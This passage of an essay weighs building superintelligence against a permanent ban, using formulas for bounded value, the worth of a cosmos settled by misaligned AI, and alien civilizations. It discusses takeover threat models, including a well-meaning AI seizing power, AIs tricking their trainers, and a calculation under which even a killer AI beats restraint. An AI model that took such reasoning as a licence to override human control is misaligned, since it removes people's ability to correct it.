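| Power of 0.014 | 51% | 28% | 9% |
| Logarithm of the number of people | 67% | 31% | 9% |
| Ceiling, half reached at one star system | 50% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Ceiling, half reached at a trillion star systems | about 100% | 67% | about 0% |

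A ceiling on value makes a ban attractive only if the ceiling is low enough for the restrained civilization to come near it. Settling one galaxy is then practically as good as settling all of them, so even a small risk of catastrophe is too much to take for the others.

Life under a ban could still be good even if the civilization keeps almost none of the possible value. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against picturing a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one as barren or neutral. Our own world with all the harm removed might be worth only that tiny fraction.

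### The common-sense utopia

The main argument for a low ceiling on value is an intuition about MacAskill and Assadi's common-sense utopia, a world of a hundred billion happy people. Few people would gamble that world for a 0.1 percent chance of the best possible cosmos. Someone who valued futures in proportion to their resources, and cared only about expected value, would take the gamble even at odds of one in 10^22.

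The ceiling on value also rules out other bad bargains. In the St. Petersburg game, a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite, yet nobody would give up everything they own to play. If value has a ceiling, some chances of winning are so small that no prize could justify a large sacrifice.

But the intuition about the utopia is too weak to support a ban, because a k of 0.1 is enough to satisfy it and still leaves the break-even risk at 99.4 percent. To refuse a technology with a 20 percent risk, people would have to prefer the utopia to an 80 percent chance of the best possible cosmos.

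Some people do have that preference, but it may not be a judgment about value. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, point out that someone might hope for the gamble's better outcome and still think it wrong to take that risk for other people. They also mention evidence that people are insensitive to scale when deciding how much to give to charity, which might make a cosmos of happy people seem little better than a planet of them. A moral objection to imposing risks can still be a good reason for a ban, but including it in *a* as well would count it twice.

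### Problems with a ceiling

One of MacAskill and Assadi's three objections to bounded value is that it breaks separability, the principle that people unaffected by a choice should make no difference to which option is better. If value is bounded, the amount a new population adds depends on how close the universe already is to the limit. The welfare of the ancient Egyptians, or of distant aliens, could therefore determine whether humanity should build superintelligence.

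Their next objection is that if the universe already contains a great deal of value, any change humanity could make would be relatively small. A curve is almost straight over a small stretch, so someone with a bounded view should make roughly the same choices as if value were proportional to resources.

Value on other worlds raises the break-even risk long before the curve looks straight. Suppose one star system alone would reach half the ceiling, and other worlds already hold as much value as B star systems of happy people. The retained share is then about 1/(B + 2). It is a half when B is 0, a third when B is 1, and 1 percent when B is 98, which raises p* to 99 percent. At that point the universe is already within about 1 percent of the ceiling. Settling the cosmos would close nearly all of the remaining gap, while a civilization in one star system would close only a hundredth of it.

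Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, proved that many other theories behave this way too. For example, average utilitarianism ranks worlds by average welfare, but as the unaffected population grows, it comes to agree with a theory that adds up how far each new person's welfare exceeds the existing average. It can therefore give great importance to creating vast numbers of people whose welfare is above that average. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the unaffected population is at least much larger than the present human one. Past animals may belong to it, and any alien civilizations would add to it. How large it must be for the theories to agree depends on the populations being compared, so past life on Earth might be enough for choices about this century but not for a choice about 10^22 star systems.

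A defender of the ceiling can apply it only to the difference humanity makes, ignoring everyone else. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this view may lead someone to reject an option that has at least as good a chance as the chosen one of reaching every possible level of total value.

This version of the view also needs a rule for combining good and bad. If each has its own separate limit, even a tiny proportion of suffering can greatly reduce the value of a large civilization. Suppose a civilization fills all 10^22 star systems, and one part in 10^22 of its resources goes to suffering. The suffering adds up to one star system's worth, which reaches half of the limit on badness. The good is close to its own limit, so the future is worth about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A restrained civilization with the same proportion of suffering in its single star system is also worth about 0.5. Its retained share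 is therefore about 1, and it should accept no risk of catastrophe to expand. If two parts in 10^22 went to suffering, the restrained civilization would be worth about 50 percent more than the larger one.

Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling avoids this problem but has another strange result. If a million galaxies of misery exactly offset some larger number of happy galaxies, the future would be no better than extinction. Adding one happy planetary system would then make it more than half as good as the best possible future.

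### When badness has no floor

MacAskill and Assadi's remaining objection is that badness has no obvious limit, even if goodness does. They imagine a future in which all the solar system's resources support beings who suffer terribly throughout very long lives. Making that society ten times larger seems to make it about ten times worse, even though the same growth might make a wonderful society much less than ten times better.

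In the break-even formula, a low ceiling can therefore raise a and push b far below zero at the same time. Suppose success is worth 1, a restrained civilization is worth 0.5, most catastrophes are worth nothing, and a cosmos devoted to suffering is worth about −10^22. If one catastrophe in 10^22 ended in such a cosmos, b would be −1 and p* would be 25 percent. If one in 10^20 did, p* would be about 0.5 percent. If one in a trillion did, the civilization should refuse any technology with a catastrophe risk above about one in 20 billion.

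Unlimited badness would not matter if goodness were also unlimited. If the worst cosmos were as bad as the best is good, a one-in-a-trillion chance of the worst would lower b by only a trillionth. The threshold collapses because only goodness is limited, which makes the worst possible loss trillions of times larger than any possible gain.

Because of the same asymmetry, V_S would be about −9 if a successful transition also carried a one-in-10^21 chance of leading to the worst cosmos. The civilization should then refuse even a perfectly safe technology, but it should also prefer extinction to success. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider it a point against bounded views that they favor extinction so easily.

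One reader who replied to Forethought doubted that the far future could contain huge numbers of lives worse than nothing, because beings able to end such lives would do so. This argument assumes that the beings have that choice, and the reader made an exception for suffering that someone creates deliberately as a threat. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) treats such threats as a serious danger in a future where groups with different values bargain. If bad outcomes weigh more heavily than good ones, threats carried out with even a small fraction of all resources could destroy most of the future's value.

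### A ceiling based on variety

*The Saturation View* (MacAskill 2026) offers a reason why value might have a ceiling. MacAskill developed the theory with Tarsney and presents it as an early draft. It starts by comparing a world full of very different excellent lives with a world of the same size in which everyone is an exact copy of the happiest person from the first. Most theories rank the second world higher, because its total and average welfare are greater. MacAskill thinks the first is better.

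On his view, each experience belongs to a type, and similar types lie close together, like neighboring shades on a color wheel. An experience adds value to its own type and to very similar ones. Each further copy adds less, and no type's value can exceed a fixed limit. The value of a world is the total across all types, minus a total calculated the same way for suffering. Value has a ceiling because both the range of types and the value of each are limited.

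A civilization on Earth may fall far short of this ceiling. MacAskill suggests that coming close to it would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. Suppose there are 10^24 forms, and that a single life achieves half the value its form can add. A hundred billion people at a time, each living a century, add up to 10^18 lives in a billion years. Even if every life were of a different form, they would produce only about one two-millionth of the possible value. A civilization spread over 10^22 star systems could have 10^40 lives, enough for 10^16 of every form, and so could come close to the ceiling. Staying on Earth would therefore keep only that small fraction, even though value is bounded.

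If the successful civilization filled the cosmos with copies of one blissful mind, however, it would realize only one form in 10^24. The varied civilization on Earth would then be worth about 500 quadrillion times as much, and it should refuse the technology whatever its risk of catastrophe. Under this theory, the value of success depends mainly on whether the people or machines in charge of the cosmos care about variety.

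The size of the effect also depends on how many copies of a form it takes to approach the limit on that form's value. MacAskill prefers a version in which copies keep nearly their full value until they are extremely numerous. If it takes 10^36 copies to reach half the limit, even 10^40 varied lives would stay far below the limit, and value would be almost proportional to resources.

The theory deals with background populations better than other bounded views do, because aliens or ancient Egyptians reduce the value of future lives only if their experiences were similar to the future ones. MacAskill regards suffering as its greatest difficulty. If there is no limit to how bad suffering can be in total, a tiny chance of a terrible future dominates every decision again. If there is a limit, more suffering hardly matters once enough similar suffering exists. A reader of Forethought's newsletter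 argued that if the relevant kinds of bliss and torment were already at their limits, it could be good to move infinitely many people from bliss to torment so that one person could eat an M&M.

A limit on suffering at least prevents the collapse described above in the break-even formula. If the lower limit on value is as far from zero as the upper limit, and success comes close to the upper limit, b cannot fall below about −1. In that case, when a is near zero, p* is at least about 50 percent.

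### How good success would be

The table compares equally well-run civilizations, but real ones could waste most of their potential. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that only a narrow range of futures come close to the best that humanity could achieve. People might, for example, treat digital minds as property or give whole galaxies to whoever grabbed them first, and a single such mistake could remove most of the value from a rich and peaceful world. They think this has happened before, because most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with evils such as slavery, which often did not look wrong at the time. Tens of billions of farm animals now live in misery every year.

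In their illustrative model, the value of the future is the product of several factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future achieves 1/32, or about 3 percent, of the maximum, and only a quarter of futures exceed 3.4 percent. Because the factors are multiplied, a very low score on one greatly reduces the value of a future that scores well on the rest. The choice of five independent factors is arbitrary, and people who cared about these factors would work to improve the scores. MacAskill himself estimates that, if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve 5 to 10 percent of its potential.

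Mistakes lower V_S, but they need not change the break-even risk. If a restrained civilization makes the same mistakes, V_R falls in the same proportion and the retained share, a, stays the same. The retained share rises if the ban prevents a mistake. A civilization that never created digital minds could not mistreat them, and if that gave it a perfect score on one of the five factors, its average value would double. A retained share of a half would then rise to 1, and no risk would be worth taking. On the proportional view, preventing the mistake makes a negligible difference. A flawless civilization in one star system, compared with a cosmos that achieved 1/32 of its potential, would have a retained share of about 3 × 10^−21.

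On some bounded views, mistakes hurt the smaller civilization more. If wasting resources has the same effect as having fewer of them, a civilization that uses the whole cosmos at 3 percent efficiency still has enough resources to come close to a low ceiling on value, but one that uses a single star system equally badly does not. Suppose one star system, used efficiently, reaches half the ceiling. Using it at 3 percent efficiency then cuts the share of possible value it keeps from 50 percent to about 3 percent.

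### Averaging over the views

Since nobody knows which view of value is right, it seems natural to average them. In one example, Moorhouse and MacAskill average three equally likely views, each scaled so that extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded ones, for an average of about 0.53. If a restrained civilization became that utopia, and success meant the best feasible future, p* would be about 47 percent.

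The result depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose the three views are instead scaled so that the utopia is worth 1 on each. The best feasible future is then worth 10,000 on the unbounded view and 1.25 on each of the others, for an average of about 3,334. The retained share drops to 0.03 percent and p* rises to 99.97 percent.

The choice matters even more if some catastrophes are terrible. In the example, the worst feasible future is worth −1 on the unbounded view, −1 on one bounded view and −10,000 on the other bounded view, which has no floor. If one catastrophe in a hundred is that bad, p* is about 1.4 percent on the first scale and 98 percent on the second.

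Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first scale because it depends on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone who always set the best feasible future at 1 would have had to cut the unbounded view's influence over ordinary choices to less than a billionth of what it had been. The methods Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible give unbounded views more weight in choices between futures better than extinction, which would raise p*. They do not claim to have settled how to compare the views.

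### Selfish wants, moral wants and who decides

People's own wants may show which kind of value function they have. Economists often claim that selfish wants are quickly satisfied while moral ones are not. A second house adds less to a person's life than the first, but saving a second child from malaria does as much good as saving the first. Suppose a person's satisfaction is the natural logarithm of the money they spend on themselves plus a thousandth of the money they spend on others. They spend the first 1,000 units on themselves, because up to that point each extra unit adds more satisfaction that way, and they give the rest to others. A person with a million units therefore gives away 99.9 percent.

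If this is right, people's view of a ban may change as they grow richer. Someone with modest means would lose little by giving up distant galaxies, since a safe and prosperous Earth could satisfy nearly all of their wants. Once the same person was rich enough to have run out of selfish uses for money, they might think that giving up the galaxies meant losing almost all of the possible value.

The evidence for this generosity is weak. *Convergence and Compromise* estimates that billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which might earn $800 billion a year, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. Some selfish wants also have no limit, such as the wish to own more galaxies than a rival.

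Some writers hope that altruists will gain influence by saving and investing more of their wealth, because they are more patient. *Should we expect the future to be good* disputes an argument of this kind by the researcher Paul Christiano and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain whether the future will be good. Even so, the ban would be hard to defend on the proportional view. If people with the right values controlled only a millionth of the cosmos, and the rest were worth nothing, a successful future would still contain 10^16 star systems' worth of value, compared with one for the restrained civilization.

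Groups who disagree about value could often make a deal after a successful transition. One group could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia while another settled the other galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. They cannot make this deal before the transition, because all of humanity either takes the risk or does not. Suppose superintelligence carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, 90 percent of people think a restrained civilization would keep nine-tenths of the value, and 10 percent think it would keep almost none. The majority would vote for a ban. Each person in the majority would gain 0.1 on their own scale by avoiding the gamble, and each person in the minority would lose 0.8. For every 100 people, the ban would produce total gains of 9 and total losses of 8. If the minority were 12 percent, the losses would exceed the gains, but the majority would still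 vote for the ban.

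## What a cosmos settled by misaligned AI is worth

Most of the calculations so far have set the catastrophe ratio, b, to zero, which assumes that a catastrophe leaves nothing of value behind. That would be true of an asteroid that killed everyone, unless aliens later settled the star systems that humans had missed. It might not be true of a misaligned AI. After taking over Earth, the AI would have a reason to settle the same 10^22 star systems that humans would otherwise have reached, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy. V_M would then depend mainly on what the AI did with those systems.

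If value is proportional to the number of good lives, what happens to the people alive at the time hardly affects V_M. Killing eight billion people would be an appalling crime, but if each star system could support a million people, the victims would be less than a billionth of a billionth of the population at stake.

Some AI catastrophes would not lead to settlement. Terrorists might use AI to design a plague, or an AI might kill everyone and then break down. If half of all catastrophes left space empty, and the other half led to an AI-settled cosmos worth a fifth as much as success, b would be 0.1.

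People disagree about how an AI-settled cosmos compares with a human-settled one and an empty one.

| View of the AI-settled cosmos | Order of the three, best first | b |
|---|---|---|
| AIs' lives matter as much as human lives and go about as well | Human-settled and AI-settled about equal, then empty | Near 1 |
| The AI does some good but wastes most of its resources | Human-settled, AI-settled, empty | Between 0 and 1 |
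| The AI creates nothing of value | Human-settled, then AI-settled and empty equal | 0 |
| The AI causes more suffering than happiness | Human-settled, empty, AI-settled | Below 0 |

A total utilitarian could rank the AI-settled cosmos above a human-settled one if AIs got more welfare out of each unit of energy than humans would. In that case b is greater than 1, and the catastrophe is the better outcome. A civilization that accepted this should build the technology at any risk, provided that success was also better than restraint.

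### Arbitrary goals

Bostrom argues that intelligence and goals are largely independent, so an extremely capable AI could have almost any goal. His best-known example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Its intelligence would only help it turn galaxies more quickly into paperclips and the machinery for making them.

Soares expects something similar, such as a universe filled with tiny molecular squiggles. He hopes people will build digital minds, befriend aliens and create a future unrecognizable today, and he is not attached to human bodies or present-day tastes. But he thinks a good future must meet many separate conditions, and that an AI's goals are unlikely to include them all by accident. Humans care about strangers partly because their ancestors lived in groups where success depended on people besides close relatives, and because those ancestors could not calculate the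 advantage of each act of kindness. An AI produced by a different process would have no particular reason to share that concern.

He sorts possible futures into seven categories.

| Category | Definition |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | The future achieves at least 95 percent of its potential value |
| Weak Utopia | It falls short of that, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious versions of human civilization |
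| Pretty Good | It is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious Meh | It is worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe, and contains a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | It is worse than an empty universe, but not close to the worst possible |
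| Strong Dystopia | It is about as bad as physics allows |

Soares treats Strong Utopia as practically certain if humans manage to aim superintelligence at what they would ideally want. If they build it but fail to do this, he gives a 90 percent chance of Unconscious Meh and almost no chance of Strong Dystopia. He calls these numbers rough and off the cuff. On these estimates, b is very close to zero. For example, if the other tenth of failures were worth a hundredth as much as success on average, b would be 0.001.

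He also thinks humans without superintelligence would do much better than a misaligned AI. He expects they would eventually settle many stars if some of them were always free to leave and start new societies. But he thinks giving up superintelligence forever would make the future orders of magnitude worse than using it well. If we take that to mean a retained share of 0.01 and set b at 0.001, the break-even risk is about 99 percent. This fits his support for a long delay over a permanent ban.

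Many writers simplify further and treat a takeover like extinction. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, groups misaligned AI takeover with human extinction as a roughly zero-value future. This assumption is convenient for studying how to improve the futures in which humans survive, but it matters much more in a decision about a ban, because b determines whether the ban is better at any level of risk.

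### AIs whose lives count

The main argument for a positive b is that the AIs might have lives worth living. Barnett (2020), in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a running thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives unaligned AIs about the same moral value as humans. He sees no reason to expect that only people are conscious if consciousness comes from physical processes. He also expects AIs to learn most of their social and moral concepts from human writing. He would therefore let them have some control over the future, as he would human children, who also don't share all of their parents' values.

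Barnett doubts that an AI will seize the world by force. He expects unaligned AIs to get legal rights, take jobs and trade with people. That would not be a catastrophe in the sense the formula uses, so its value belongs in V_S. But his argument applies to takeovers too. An AI that took over would replace humans with other beings, whereas an asteroid would leave no successors, so showing that an AI takeover destroys nearly all future value requires further assumptions.

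Even Bostrom's paperclip maker might not be worthless on this view. Someone who longs for a luxury watch gets real satisfaction from owning one, though a watch is no nobler than a paperclip. If the machines were conscious and enjoyed reaching their goal, a galaxy of them might contain an enormous amount of happiness. Some utilitarians value satisfied preferences instead of pleasant experiences, and for them the outcome might have value even if the machines weren't conscious.

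Barnett is also skeptical of human benevolence. Humans run factory farms, and he expects ordinary consumption to shape how the cosmos is used more than moral values will. If both humans and AIs spent nearly all their resources on their own wants, the welfare of other minds would be mostly a by-product of the economy in either case, and b would be close to 1.

The best reply is that people who are trying to create value can create far more of it per unit of resources than an economy does by accident. Suppose humans devoted 1 percent of their resources to producing as much welfare as possible, and each of those units did a thousand times as much good as a unit of ordinary activity. Their total would be 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1, or about 11. An AI civilization with only ordinary activity would total 1, so b, the ratio of the two totals, would be about 0.09. If the AIs devoted a thousandth of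 their resources to the same purpose, their total would rise to about 2 and b to about 0.18. The result depends on how much each side cares about creating good lives. Some humans certainly care about this, but nobody knows whether a future AI would.

In the LessWrong thread *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, Neyman asked other people who work on alignment whether a misaligned AI would create a world that "rounds to zero". One commenter estimated that, by their own values, human control of the future would achieve about two thirds of the value that their own control would, and AI control about a ninth. Dividing 1/9 by 2/3 gives a b of about 0.17. The commenter was "incredibly unconfident" in these figures and left out any gains from trade with other civilizations.

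The commenter valued human control above AI control mostly because they expected humans to reflect on their values. They expected more than half of the computing power that humans controlled across the galaxies to go to purposes chosen after careful thought, because people who never reflected on their values probably wouldn't want galaxies. Barnett thinks it wishful to expect humans to settle on ideal moral values through argument.

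Another reply to Barnett is that keeping humans in control preserves the option of handing over the galaxies later if it turns out that unaligned AIs would have wonderful lives, whereas humans could not undo a takeover. V_S would then be at least as high as V_M, as long as the humans in charge would recognize the better choice and make it. That condition is demanding, because people with the power to give away galaxies might prefer to keep them.

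### When handing over the world is better than taking a risk

Christiano asks which unaligned AIs would be "good successors", meaning AIs valuable enough in themselves that people should be glad to leave them the universe. He doesn't think every AI descendant would qualify. Optimists picture AI children who spread through space making their own strange art, but he finds it just as realistic to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through space to maximize something like profit.

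A good successor would be useful if humans did not trust themselves to align an AI. Let s be the successor's value as a share of V_S. Handing over the world is better than trying to build an aligned AI at a 10 percent risk of extinction if s is above 0.9, or at a 50 percent risk if s is above 0.5. It is better than a permanent ban if s is greater than the retained share, a. Someone who thinks a restrained civilization keeps almost nothing should therefore prefer even a very mediocre successor to a ban.

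One candidate is a simulated civilization that eventually learns about the real world. A commenter objected that people would welcome such a civilization only if its values were already close to their own, which would make it effectively aligned. Part of this dispute is about definitions, because Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, and a civilization could be kind without doing that. The simulated beings might also fail to align an AI of their own and lose control to it.

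A commenter in Barnett's thread describes a plan B for alignment, which is to make a misaligned AI a good successor. If the risk of takeover is 20 percent, raising b from 0 to 0.2 increases the expected value of building by 0.04 of V_S, as much as cutting the risk to 16 percent would. A higher b also weakens the case for a ban, because a failed transition would lose less.

### Suffering and conflict

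The cosmos might also be worse than empty. Sotala and Gloor argue that suffering risks, meaning outcomes that bring severe suffering on an astronomical scale, are about as severe and as probable as the risk of extinction. Even without being cruel, an AI that placed no value on avoiding suffering might run vast numbers of conscious subprograms that suffered while doing its work. A mind clever enough to foresee damage might have little use for pain, but fear or stress could still help motivate it.

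A successfully aligned AI might also cause such suffering if it had been taught to care only about humans. That suffering would lower V_S, and b compares V_M with V_S, so the risk of suffering favors a ban only to the extent that the restrained civilization would avoid it.

Partial success at alignment could be more dangerous than complete failure. An AI that only wanted paperclips would not care about minds like ours, but one whose goals partly overlapped with human values would be more likely to create such minds, and could treat them very well or very badly. Soares makes this point about aliens and AIs in general, though he expects the overlap to do more good than harm.

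Conflict is another possible source of suffering. The commenter who gave the one-ninth estimate also thought that perhaps half of the value of AI control would come from acausal trade, in which civilizations cooperate by predicting each other's choices because they are too far apart to communicate. Another commenter under Neyman's post replied that the value might well be negative, and put the expected value of a universe under misaligned AI below zero, partly because they gave some weight to ethical views that focus on suffering. A misaligned AI might compete with better civilizations to manipulate vulnerable AIs elsewhere, and civilizations might commit to threats. The first commenter answered that carrying out threats wastes resources, and guessed that civilizations would extort less than 5 percent of all usable resources and that trade might add about 10 percent to the value of our universe,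 but was "wildly uncertain" about both figures.

They also differed about how bad an AI's indifference could be. The first commenter guessed that the worst use of a unit of computing might be about five times as bad as the best use is good, but expected suffering that arose as a side effect to be far milder. If 1 percent of the AI's computing produced suffering at 1 percent of the worst intensity, and success meant the best possible use of everything, b would be −0.0005, which is practically zero. For b to fall to −1, a fifth of all resources would have to go to the worst possible suffering in the average catastrophe. Indifference seems unlikely to lead to that, but sadism, revenge or carrying out a threat might.

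Someone who gives suffering more weight can assign a negative b to a much happier cosmos. An AI civilization with ten units of happiness for every unit of suffering would seem better than nothing to someone who counts suffering five times as heavily as happiness, but worse than nothing to someone who counts it twenty times as heavily.

### Why the sign of b matters so much

When a is near zero, the break-even risk becomes p* = 1/(1 − b), which is about 91 percent for b = −0.1, 50 percent for b = −1, and about 9 percent for b = −10. If b is 0.17, the value from the exchange under Neyman's post, p* is 120 percent, so the civilization should build even if takeover is certain.

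Almost any positive b leads to that conclusion if the restrained civilization has only one star system. A misaligned AI that used one part in 10^20 of the cosmos well, and did nothing good or bad with the rest, would create a hundred star systems' worth of value. That is a hundred times as much as the restrained civilization would create, so by the formula, building such an AI on purpose would be better than restraint. Raising b from 0.1 to 0.9 doesn't change the decision, but lowering it from −0.1 to −0.9 cuts p* from 91 to 53 percent.

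A low ceiling on value does not avoid this result. If one star system used well reaches half the ceiling, the restrained civilization is worth 0.5 and the AI with a hundred good star systems is worth 0.99. A low ceiling makes a ban look attractive if a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, but here it makes a mostly wasted cosmos look almost as good as possible, as long as the AI does no harm with the rest.

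If value is proportional to resources, no plausible change in the other inputs affects p* as much as the sign of b does. Giving the restrained civilization a thousandth of the reachable matter instead of one star system lowers p* only to 99.9 percent when b is zero. The sign of b matters less to someone who thinks a restrained civilization would keep most of the value. If a is 0.9, changing b from 0.1 to −1 lowers p* from 11 percent to 5 percent.

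The sign of b is hard to determine because a rare outcome can reverse it. Suppose that out of every hundred takeovers, 89 create nothing, ten create half as much value as success, and one creates terrible suffering. The good outcomes contribute 0.05 to b. If the terrible one is five times as bad as success is good, it cancels them. If it is 20 times as bad, b is −0.15 and p* is 87 percent. If it is 105 times as bad, b is −1 and p* is 50 percent. Two people who agree about the other 99 takeovers could therefore disagree about whether a ban could ever be worthwhile, because they disagree about how bad the terrible one is.

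Many people will find it monstrous to build a machine that is certain to kill everyone because it might fill a hundred star systems with happy beings. The formula adds up welfare and ignores the rights of the people killed. Someone who values the human species for its own sake will also reject this calculation, and might give a cosmos of happy AIs no value at all. Barnett sees this view as human supremacism. The objection about rights does not depend on species, since killing eight billion people to make room for happier humans would also be wrong.

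### Are the machines conscious?

Soares thinks that consciousness might be an accident of human evolution and that a very powerful mind could lack it. He imagines a time machine that tries a random sequence of actions, checks whether the universe is full of paperclips, and resets time if it isn't. The machine would seem to overcome every obstacle skillfully, yet it would do no thinking. He also warns against inferring inner experience from behavior. If what mattered morally was the silent thought "I sneezed" that follows a sneeze, a dog's sneeze would not be evidence that dogs have the thought.

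The time machine shows that achieving difficult goals does not logically require consciousness. It is weak evidence about whether AIs that people could actually build would be conscious, because those AIs have to model the world, remember and plan. Those who expect machine consciousness point to octopuses, which many people believe to be conscious. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a very simple animal that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness seems to have evolved at least twice. Several leading theories also explain consciousness by how a system processes information, and a computer could process information in the same way as a brain. But octopuses and humans both evolved by natural selection as animals with bodies to protect, and an AI might reach the same abilities by another route.

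Uncertainty about consciousness reduces the size of b without changing its sign. If AIs would have lives as good as human ones but there is only a 70 percent chance that they would be conscious, b is 0.7. If their lives would be as bad as human lives are good, the same 70 percent chance makes b −0.7 and p* 59 percent. Someone who is sure that machines cannot feel has no reason to fear that they will suffer, and should set p* close to 100 percent if a is near zero and AIs create no conscious beings of other kinds.

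### What trained systems come to value

An AI's goals will depend on how people train it, which makes a random goal like making paperclips less likely. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* observes that trainers reward AI models for being helpful, honest and harmless, whereas evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty. Trainers can also monitor a model's behavior far more closely than a society can monitor its citizens. The essay therefore expects future AIs to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person does, though trainers might accidentally reward a superhuman AI for tricking them.

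The essay also gives a reason for pessimism. A growing share of training takes place in automated environments, where a program checks whether the AI has completed a task such as writing software. This training rewards drives such as the drive to make steady progress, keep code well organized and avoid anything the task does not require. An AI that took over with only those drives might fill the galaxies with efficient projects that benefited nobody, much like Christiano's automated corporation. Forethought suggests training AI programmers in virtual companies instead, where they would deal with colleagues and customers and sometimes be evaluated on how well they treated them.

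V_M depends on the AIs that would actually take over, which are probably worse than the average AI. Suppose that of 100 possible AIs, 90 would create 0.6 times the value of success and ten would create nothing of value, for an average of 0.54. If all ten of the worthless AIs would seize power but only nine of the others would, the average takeover would be worth 0.28.

How far the value drops depends on why an AI would seize power. Trainers try to give an AI good goals and also to make it accept human control. A takeover proves that the second effort failed, but the first may have partly succeeded. An AI that wanted people to flourish might take over because it expected to achieve that better than they would. Forethought therefore regards a takeover as strong evidence that an AI is uncooperative but only moderate evidence that its values are bad. On that reasoning, b could be well above zero,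 although the AI's willingness to overrule everyone would suggest that it had little respect for their interests.

### Who controls a success

Estimates of b also depend on V_S, which is easy to set too high by comparing a realistic takeover with an idealized success. Neyman later put the chance of avoiding AI takeover at 75 percent, and the chance of an extremely good future if takeover is avoided at 20 percent. He thinks most of the possible value lies in those extremely good futures, so on his estimates V_S is not much more than a fifth of the best possible value.

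A lower V_S moves b further from zero, whether b is positive or negative. Suppose an AI-settled cosmos is as bad as a tenth of the best possible future is good. If success means the best possible future, b is −0.1 and p* is 91 percent when a is near zero. If success is worth a fifth as much, b is −0.5 and p* is 67 percent. So in this case, assuming that wise people will control a successful AI makes a ban look worse than it is.

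Neyman's figures also affect which kind of work is most useful. If a future after AI takeover is worth nothing, raising the chance of a very good future once takeover is avoided by one percentage point adds 0.75% of the best future's value, and raising the chance of avoiding takeover by one point adds 0.2%. If a future after takeover is worth a tenth of the best future, the gain from avoiding takeover falls to 0.1%.

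A person or small group might also use an obedient AI to take over the world. Forethought leans toward thinking this would be worse than a takeover by the AI itself. People who seize absolute power are more likely than others to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and some are sadistic or vengeful. Trainers would try to keep these traits out of an AI. A human ruler might also make disastrous mistakes in dealing with threats from rivals, though following an AI's advice would reduce them. But human values are more familiar than an AI's might be, and a ruler who already had everything would have less reason to mistreat people. Forethought's conclusion is tentative and depends on future AIs being trained roughly as well as the models its argument describes.

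A permanent dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe, so its probability belongs in p and its value belongs in V_M. Estimates of AI risk that cover only misaligned AI leave both out. Including the risk of dictatorship also changes the value of alignment, because an AI that reliably obeys its operators will obey a tyrant who operates it. Suppose a takeover by AI is worth 0.2, a takeover by a human is worth −0.5, and any other future is worth 1. If the chances of the two takeovers are 20 percent and 5 percent, building AI has an expected value of 0.765. Halving the risk of AI takeover would raise this to 0.845. But if the same work also doubled the risk of human takeover to 10 percent by making AI more obedient, the expected value would be only 0.77.

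## How alien civilizations change the comparison

The comparison has so far treated the galaxies that humanity never reaches as empty forever. If other civilizations exist, they may settle some of those galaxies, so a ban on superintelligence would lose less than the comparison suggests. Building superintelligence would displace those aliens, whether the project succeeded or produced a misaligned AI that spread through the same galaxies.

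### Aliens in the break-even formula

Consider the resources that a successful civilization from Earth would eventually use. Let f be the fraction of them that others would use if nobody from Earth did. Let x be the value others would create per unit of resources, relative to the successful civilization. If the restrained civilization keeps almost nothing itself, a ban still leaves f × x of the value of success, so

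p* = (1 − f × x) / (1 − b)

Suppose f and x are both 0.5, so aliens would create a quarter of the value that success would. If a misaligned AI creates nothing (b = 0), p* falls from about 100 percent to 75 percent. If it creates a tenth as much value as success (b = 0.1), p* falls from 111 percent to 83 percent, so a ban that no risk could justify without aliens is justified when the risk exceeds 83 percent.

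| Value others would create (f × x) | b = −1 | b = 0 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 63% | 125% | 139% | 250% |
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 111% | 200% |
| 0.25 | 38% | 75% | 83% | 150% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 10% | 11% | 20% |

A ban can be the better choice at some level of risk only if f × x is greater than b. An AI that creates 0.1 where aliens would have created 0.25 leaves the universe worse off by 0.15, even though its own projects have some value. In the top row, the aliens cause more suffering than happiness, so a ban is less attractive because banning the technology leaves the galaxies to them.

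The formula assumes that every catastrophe ends with an AI taking the galaxies. An engineered plague would leave them to the aliens, as a ban would. If half of all catastrophes left the galaxies to the aliens, and in the other half an AI took them and created nothing of value, p* in the first example would be 86 percent instead of 75.

This suggests a way to make building AI less dangerous. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Maxime Riché (2025) proposes giving early AI systems a preference against settling space, which people could remove once they could reliably correct the systems. If the preference held, an AI that took over Earth would leave the galaxies to others. But an AI that had escaped control in other ways might well drop the preference.

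### Whether anyone else is there

The Milky Way has hundreds of billions of stars, yet astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues in 1950, "Where are they?" Scientists usually use the Drake equation to estimate how many civilizations to expect. It multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets that develop life and how long a detectable civilization lasts.

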